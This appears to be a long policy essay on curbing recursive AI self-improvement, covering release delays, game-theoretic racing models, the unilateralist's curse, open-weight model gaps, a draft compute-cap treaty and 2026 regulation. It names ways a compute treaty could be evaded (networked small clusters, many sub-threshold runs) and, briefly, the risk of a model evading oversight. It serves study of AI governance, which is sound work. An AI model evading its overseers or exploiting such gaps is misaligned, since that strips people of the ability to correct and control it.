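The main criticism is that the period is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Claude would need six more generations to reach the capability levels he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, the lower half of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model can continue doing research while the new one waits.

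Burtsev's model gives a similar result. In the earlier example, with a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a lead could grow by at most 44% a year. Adding 14 days to the delay lowers that maximum to about 40%, and adding 60 to 90 days lowers it to between 28% and 32%.

But a fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster, so it would do a good deal at the pace people fear most, even though it does little at today's pace. If a new model could otherwise start improving its successor after four weeks, a 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to six weeks and cut the number of cycles in a year by a third. However fast research became, there could be no more than 26 cycles a year, whereas a true runaway needs the time per cycle to keep shrinking towards zero. Amodei's claim that even a short wait would help to keep the process from "accelerating out of control" is therefore stronger than Häggström's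 comparison suggests. The wait would have this effect only if Anthropic still kept to it when each fortnight had become much more valuable.

### Costly, and sometimes kept

Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. Anthropic delayed its next model in the same month that it listed on the stock market, and Amodei says no safety incident forced the delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

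OpenAI's September pause is less clear evidence of voluntary restraint. Its agents had already entered government websites, and its president was about to attend a White House meeting on AI. Continuing might have hurt the company more than stopping. A pause after a public embarrassment shows that pressure can work, but a runaway self-improvement loop inside a company might not embarrass it until the loop was far advanced.

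Amodei thinks restraint by one company can also spread. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. OpenAI has since committed to outside evaluators too, which fits his account, although the White House was also encouraging companies to admit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes that a company in second place can set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying in front.

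Competitors can copy an evaluator's desk or a 14-day wait without losing much, but they seem less likely to copy a stop that might last a year. A limit on self-improvement could require such a stop, because nobody knows how long it would take to develop reliable ways of monitoring a much more capable model. Anthropic's 2023 promise was the only commitment here that could have required one, and the company withdrew it, saying its competitors would not wait.

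The delay to Anthropic's next model will be a small test of this in January 2027. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. By then, its shareholders will know what competitors have released during the delay.

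## A game between developers who can each break the limit

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is hard to reach if both men want it.

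Conitzer, a game theorist, worked through the simplest version of the problem in November 2026, after people at the FAR.AI event disagreed about whether it was a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player that starts and nothing to the other, but it causes an expected damage of r to each player. If both start, each suffers an expected damage of 2r. If neither does, both get 0.

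The result depends on r:

- **At r = 1/4**, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1/2, so nobody has a reason to regret it.
- **At r = 3/4**, each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2. They would have been better off if neither had started.
- **At r = 3/2**, starting costs a player more than it brings in, so neither starts.

In general, a developer gains by starting whenever r is below 1, and starting together leaves both worse off whenever r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If everyone shared the beliefs of the people who fear self-improvement most, developers would not race in this version of the game.

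But a second self-improvement process may add no danger to the first. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster, or never does, and people don't know which. Under this assumption, with r = 3/2, a player should hold back if the other holds back. If the other starts, the player faces the same danger either way and might as well start too and collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

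### Why the diagnosis matters

These are Conitzer's payoffs for the two games, with A's payoff first in each pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, r is 3/4 and the damage adds up:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, r is 3/2 and the damage does not add up:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
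| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both companies promise to hold back. In the first table, A gains 0.25 by breaking the promise, whether or not B keeps it. Better information about B doesn't help, because A would start even if it were certain that B was keeping its word. A penalty of more than 0.25 for starting would help, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

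In the second table, breaking the promise by starting gives A −0.5 whatever B does. Holding back gives A 0 if B also holds back and −1.5 if B starts, so A does better to hold back if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to do the same. An inspector whom both sides believed could give them that confidence without punishing anybody.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither tenant would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one tenant is going to light candles, the other's choice won't affect whether the building burns down, so they might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds it odd that both tenants would end up lighting candles, since the natural thing is to light none. His best explanation is habit. The tenants had always lit tiny candles, and when the shops began to sell only large ones, they still expected each other to light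 them. AI companies may likewise expect each other to push ahead because they always have.

Conitzer acknowledges that real companies have no single button to press, but suggests that a clear red line could make crossing it a definite decision rather than a gradual drift.

### Beliefs about danger and about winning

Conitzer thinks the damage from two processes probably adds up partly, rather than fully or not at all. Suppose the second process does half as much damage as the first. If r is below 2/3, both players start, and both are better off than if neither had. They face a prisoner's dilemma if r is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt if it is between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, neither starts, whatever the other does. A company that comes to believe self-improvement is more dangerous can therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma, where promises fail, to a stag hunt, where they can work.

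The same pattern appears in more realistic models where companies develop AI over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the danger is low compared with the profits, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company is ahead of that research. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, only pacing is stable if it is high, and in between the companies could settle into either. Faster safety research, more patient companies and the threat that a breach would set off a race all favour pacing. That threat is missing from a game played only once.

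Beliefs about winning can have the opposite effect. Conitzer's game has no extra payoff for starting alone. If a sole starter gained an additional 1, for example by dominating the market, A would get 0.5 instead of −0.5 for starting alone in the second table. That is more than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose instead that companies fear losing, and that one left behind by a rival loses an additional 1. The game is still a stag hunt, because the loss occurs only if the rival breaks the limit, but A now has to be 80% sure that B will keep to it, instead of 67%. Assurance about B can persuade A to keep to the limit if A is afraid of losing, but not if A hopes to win alone.

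Commentators disagree about which beliefs are right. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the United States and China as in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the loser may become subordinate to the winner. It suggests that a country confident of winning may be tempted to race, but that uncertainty about the technology means neither side can count on winning.

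The statements by Hassabis and Amodei don't show which game their companies are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everybody hold back. It would be more revealing to ask whether the companies would go ahead if they knew that everyone else had stopped and that nobody would find out.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' willingness to develop unsafely depended on what their opponent had done and whether they themselves were behind. Their general attitude to risk predicted it poorly. People playing a laboratory game have much less at stake than a company does, but the finding is some evidence that one breach of a limit could lead to others.

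### Six developers instead of two

Suppose six developers agree to a limit, and each has a 10% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep it for a year is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one breaks it is about 47%. Over two years, that chance rises to 72%. To keep the yearly figure below 10%, each developer would need a more than 98% chance of keeping the limit each year.

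Reassurance is also harder when there are more developers. In the stag hunt above, a company should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that nobody else will start. It can be that sure of one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, but the chance that five such rivals all hold back is only 59%, so a company facing five should start too. Every developer can make the same calculation, and the agreement collapses even though each of them would probably have kept it.

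Real developers' decisions are not independent, because they face pressure from the same investors and governments, and a discovery that makes self-improvement easier would tempt all of them at once. If each still had a 10% chance of defecting but they always defected together, the chance of any defection would fall from 47% to 10%, but all six would break the limit in the same year when it happened.

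If the 10% is each developer's chance of being the first to break the limit, the chance of a first breach is still 47%, and other developers may then copy it. A company that expects a breach may also break the limit early to avoid being left behind, which raises the 10% itself. The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning about how quickly small risks add up, not as a forecast.

### The most optimistic developer decides

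A limit can fail even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. They all want only the common good, but each has to estimate whether the action would help, and each estimate contains a random error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens as soon as one person thinks it is a good idea.

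If the probability that one person wrongly approves a harmful action is p, the probability that at least one of N people does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of the action is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly approves the action 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with six it is 65%. A larger group's average estimate is usually more accurate, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to overstate the value more as the group grows.

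For self-improvement, this means that the developer who thinks the danger is smallest determines the risk for all the others, even if it is neither reckless nor greedy. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but developers who read the same research will share some of their mistakes. Shared mistakes weaken the curse but make it more likely that the whole group is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote. In their model, with five developers and the same assumptions, a majority would wrongly approve the action about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one developer would go ahead alone. Without a vote, each developer could demand stronger evidence before acting, since being the only one in favour is a sign of having made a mistake. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse is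 therefore not inevitable for perfectly rational agents. Companies would still have to apply this reasoning to their own optimism, against their commercial interest.

Researchers have deferred to the group before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, and it held until a conference the next year produced guidelines. But some valuable acts have been unilateral, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and a rule of deference might have prevented them. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A vote among leading AI developers would therefore leave out everyone who declined to build AI systems because they seemed too dangerous.

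### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when developers show each other what they are doing, even though this seems the obvious remedy if suspicion drives the race. In the paper's model, teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, the result is a disaster for everybody.

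The value of µ determines how much skill matters. If it is 2, the most skilled team can gain up to twice as much from skill as from abandoning safety. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds its AI safely. At 0, it doesn't mind, and at 1, it minds as much as a disaster. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
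|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it lets a team see when a rival is close. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader knows it is 0.3 ahead. If it chooses a safety level above 0.3, a rival that takes no precautions can overtake it. It therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would change who wins.

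In the table, more teams and more enmity increase the danger, although extra teams can reduce it in some cases where each knows only its own capability. The last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, is an exception to the main result because full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. The safest column isn't available today because companies constantly test their own models. The practical choice is between the last two columns, where openness has a smaller effect and can either increase or reduce the danger.

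The case for openness is strongest when developers can agree to stop, an option that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too. If the rival would notice too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies find it harder to sustain pacing if they can hide their internal models for a while, because a defector can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

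In these models, each company may still prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies have only moderate trust in each other, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, while a lot more can restore it. With very low trust, the companies race to disaster in every case.

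The two kinds of model deal with different information. Knowing that a rival is 0.3 behind encourages a leader to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped allows the leader to stop too. Developers could try to share only whether they have stopped, for example by having an inspector report whether each company is below the limit but keep the scores secret. Publishing pretraining losses, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, reveals more about where developers stand in the race than about whether they are keeping to a limit.

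### How far behind the followers are

How much one defector matters depends partly on whether the total danger is the sum of the danger each developer poses. If it is, a limit kept by five out of six developers removes most of the danger. If it isn't, one defector is as dangerous as six, and the limit only delays the danger until that defector reaches the line.

That time may be short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful guide because outsiders can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the closed developers stopped and Moonshot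 advanced at their recent pace, it would match their current public models in about three months. It might take longer, because followers can learn from the leaders' work and would have less to copy.

Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI found that the gap on its capabilities index has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public scores may therefore make the followers look closer than they are. The leaders also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in AI research is probably longer than these measures show.

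The lead shows little sign of compounding so far. Raschka's figures for major open-weight models at release have gone up and down, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's average rose only from three months to four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, the gap would close within a year. But METR later estimated 3.6 months for leading models, so open models may no longer be improving faster.

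The gap in ability between two developers can also grow while the gap in time stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays three months behind lacks advances that used to take six months.

Burtsev's model can be used to estimate when a small lead would become decisive. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a lead worth three months of progress could grow to at most 4.3 months' worth in a year. With a ratio of 2, it could grow to a full year's worth. A company that believes the ratio is close to 1 can risk letting a rival get slightly ahead while inspectors investigate. A company that believes it is 2 has much more to gain from breaking the limit first, and more to fear from a rival that does. The estimates of the ratio are too uncertain to show which company is right.

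*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that only the most advanced company creates danger, so under the pacing strategy the leader waits while the follower continues until it catches up. A limit on capability would also let followers continue until they caught up, and the leader would lose its advantage.

Developers also can't recall a model after publishing its weights. If an open-weight model could sustain self-improvement, the decision to break the limit would no longer be up to six companies alone. Under the assumptions of the unilateralist's curse, if 50 actors decided independently, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead is more than 99.9%. But most people who download such a model don't have enough chips to do much AI research with it.

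## A draft treaty that limits computing power instead

A company that expects its rivals to break a voluntary limit might still accept one that governments imposed on everybody. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a limit as a treaty between states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors would count the computation used to train an AI system instead of assessing how capable it is. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide cap on computation, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

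Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. The draft relies on a weaker premise, that a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify stopping. The treaty would halt progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, and keep it halted for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign.

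### What the draft forbids

The unit of measurement is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a chip. The draft sets these limits on any process that adjusts a model's weights:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, training is banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, the developer must show its code and data to an international technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
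- **Below 10²²**, nobody needs permission.
- **Further training of a finished model** is banned above 10²³. This covers models that existed before the treaty.

The ban would start at less computing power than leading developers already use to train models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

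The rules on chips make these limits enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. If they could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

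The draft also bans some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

A violation could lead to closer monitoring, the loss of chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

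The draft therefore answers all five questions about a limit, which none of the earlier proposals does. It also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so no one has to prove what a developer intended.

### Why chips are easier to inspect than ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, calculate in advance how many operations the training will take. A company can train a model to score worse on a perplexity test, but the worse score wouldn't reduce the number of operations or hide the electricity used.

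Large clusters are also easy to spot. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Smaller clusters take longer to reach the limit but are harder to find. The times here assume that chips run at half their maximum speed, using a low-precision format:

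| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard the cluster is to find | When monitoring should begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

The last column comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and declare every cluster above the limit. The appendix is more realistic, because smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone, according to Scher and colleagues, and those chips may be spread over many sites.

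A cheat could also combine small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips would cost about $5 million and could reach 10²⁴ operations in 73 days if they worked together without losing speed. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips networked for a shared task as one cluster, but each site would look like a permitted cluster. Slow connections between sites currently make such training inefficient, so the draft bans research on improving it.

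### How better methods weaken the cap

The paper cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap would achieve after one year what 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have achieved at the start. After two years, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. If the computation needed fell to a tenth each year, the faster estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the cap would allow the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations after two years.

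Governments could offset two years of threefold annual progress by lowering the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. After three years, the cluster limit would have to be less than one chip. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

This is why the draft treaty would ban research. Even a partly effective ban would help. If it halved the pace of improvement, the cap would permit three times the effective compute after two years instead of nine times. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A small team might develop a similar idea without warning.

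Running a finished model is another weak point, because it takes computation but is not training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it works for longer, and it can do AI research without changing its own weights. In 2025, the draft's authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. But they argued that once AI could do a substantial share of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive inspections.

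A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research. The paper's argument implies that a treaty signed now would probably need those inspections. Inspectors can fit slow cables that let a cluster serve customers but not train large models. The cables would not stop the cluster from running agents that design better training methods. From outside, an agent writing research code may look much like one writing code for a bank.

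The agents would still need to test their ideas. If research computing drives much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, restricting experiments would slow them down. But the draft limits the computing power used in each training run, not the total used across all runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in 100 seconds, so it could do more than 800 runs a day, each just under the level that requires permission. Inspectors at the site would see the activity, but to stop it they would have to show that it was forbidden research. A cap on the total computing power a company uses for AI research would address this more directly.

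### The Soviet programme that a treaty did not stop

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can secretly break a ban that has no inspections. The convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official depositaries, was expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and employed tens of thousands of people.

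In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach but had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban on biological weapons took effect.

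This record supports the draft's emphasis on inspection, but it should also lower expectations of whistleblowers. The authors expect that a secret AI project would involve many people, and that some would fear superintelligence and report the project. They would offer these people asylum. Biopreparat also involved a great many people, yet more than a decade passed before a scientist of Pasechnik's rank got out.

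The comparison with biological weapons is less useful for chips. A government can grow bacteria from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, but it can't produce advanced chips that way, and a large data centre needs a visible supply of power. The comparison fits research on training methods much better, since a few people with ordinary computers could do that research inside an institute with an innocent name.

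In other ways, an AI treaty would be harder to make work. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. AI has great military and economic value, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. The world also survived the Soviet breach, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive one successful breach of this treaty.

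The draft's inspection clause might not have resolved the dispute over Sverdlovsk either. It lets inspectors visit a suspected undeclared site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

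After a veto, the accusing country would be left with its own intelligence services, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, so the threat of force is much less believable against these two countries, which matter most, than against a small one. Adopting the chemical weapons rule would help, but China and the United States might then refuse to sign.

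### Computation limits already in force

Two existing laws use training computation as a threshold, but neither requires a developer to stop training a model that exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework.

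| | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | A ban | Covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and security | Largely outside |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and reporting | Covered by reporting duties |

The last column matters most for self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever selling it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that rules that depend on public release miss this kind of research. The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, that generally excludes a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for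 others. A company could argue that a model used only for research fits this description, though a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the next product.

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks. This gives the state some warning of a runaway loop but no power to halt one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

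Better methods also weaken these thresholds. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the new model would fall outside SB 53. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. That flexibility helps, but it requires judging what a model can do, which a computation threshold was supposed to avoid.

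### Auditing what people understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a different limit, under which research could continue only while the people responsible for it still understood it. The limit would not depend on how capable the AI was or how fast it was progressing, so nobody would need to settle on a capability threshold or an acceleration factor.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts working inside a company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains models. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like the oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers explain what they did, why they chose that design and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important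 part of the design, the code and the process.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must suspend any release that depends on it, including internal use. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. The company may appeal, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime. The researchers should face no personal punishment, since punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

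This would catch the manager who approves 400 proposals a day without reading them, while the Beijing red line might not. It would also let an outsider check whether a company meets Clymer and colleagues' demand that staff understand their own company's research.

The rarer failures are, the more audits it takes to find one. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it would take 90 to reach 99%. Auditors could improve these odds by concentrating on suspicious cases, such as large changes that nobody seems to have reviewed.

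Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public code from more than 2,000 AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor produced rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. This is roughly the drop we would expect if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code. The drop suggests that attention declined, but a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it, and work inside the leading companies may look different.

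Under the proposal, examiners have to draw the line by deciding how much understanding is enough. That is probably easier than judging whether progress has doubled, because they can keep asking questions. But a team can pass without explaining why its model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. Researchers may also have learned what they know from an AI system's own account of its work, which could be persuasive but wrong.

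No company has tried these audits. A company that adopted them alone would be limited to the speed of its people while its rivals worked at machine speed. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think the best protection against this competitive pressure would be a law requiring the audits at all the competing laboratories.

### Proposals for binding rules in 2026

OpenAI asked for mandatory US safety rules in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote that the rules should depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the handful of companies building the most advanced systems. Lehane also wanted countries to adopt compatible standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A law based on capabilities would track the danger better than one based on a count of operations, but Congress would have to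 settle the measurement questions that OpenAI's own framework leaves open.

An earlier OpenAI blueprint for the law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, to evaluate the most capable models, but the agency could only recommend changes, not block a release. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought it was a serious starting point but warned that Congress might weaken the rules further, or that the government might enforce them selectively or not at all. By then, states could no longer act themselves. Fines in the millions would not be enough on their own to make companies like OpenAI comply, and fines in the billions probably wouldn't be either.

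The largest American technology companies meanwhile agreed to internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight, as reported in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Such an agreement can take effect sooner than a law, but companies can withdraw from it, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause.

Britain wants an international agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that it chairs in 2027. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute, in an exchange reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the letter, the institute reported evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, and called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. The institute also found no reliable proof that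 current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham responded with a principle that people must always keep control of AI, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) urges all nations to adopt it. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. "Human control" is at least as vague as "human approval" in the Beijing statement, so the checks would have to define it precisely. The G20 also cannot enforce what its members agree to.

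The United States has been moving in another direction. In September, G20 members agreed on principles for emerging technologies meant to speed up innovation and investment (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). The same week, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. That would rule out both the international organisation that Altman and Pachocki proposed in June to coordinate a slowdown and the technical body in MIRI's draft.

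Other governments seem more willing. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement* but said the situation required practical solutions. The treaty's drafters suggest how governments could begin without agreeing to a ban. The United States and China could first tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them.

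### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that enforcing a red line would take authoritarian control, and the draft treaty gives them reason to. It would let foreign officials question scientists and follow their careers, and it would make teaching some parts of computer science illegal. About 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, but tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If dangerous research became possible on small computers, governments would have a reason to watch many more people.

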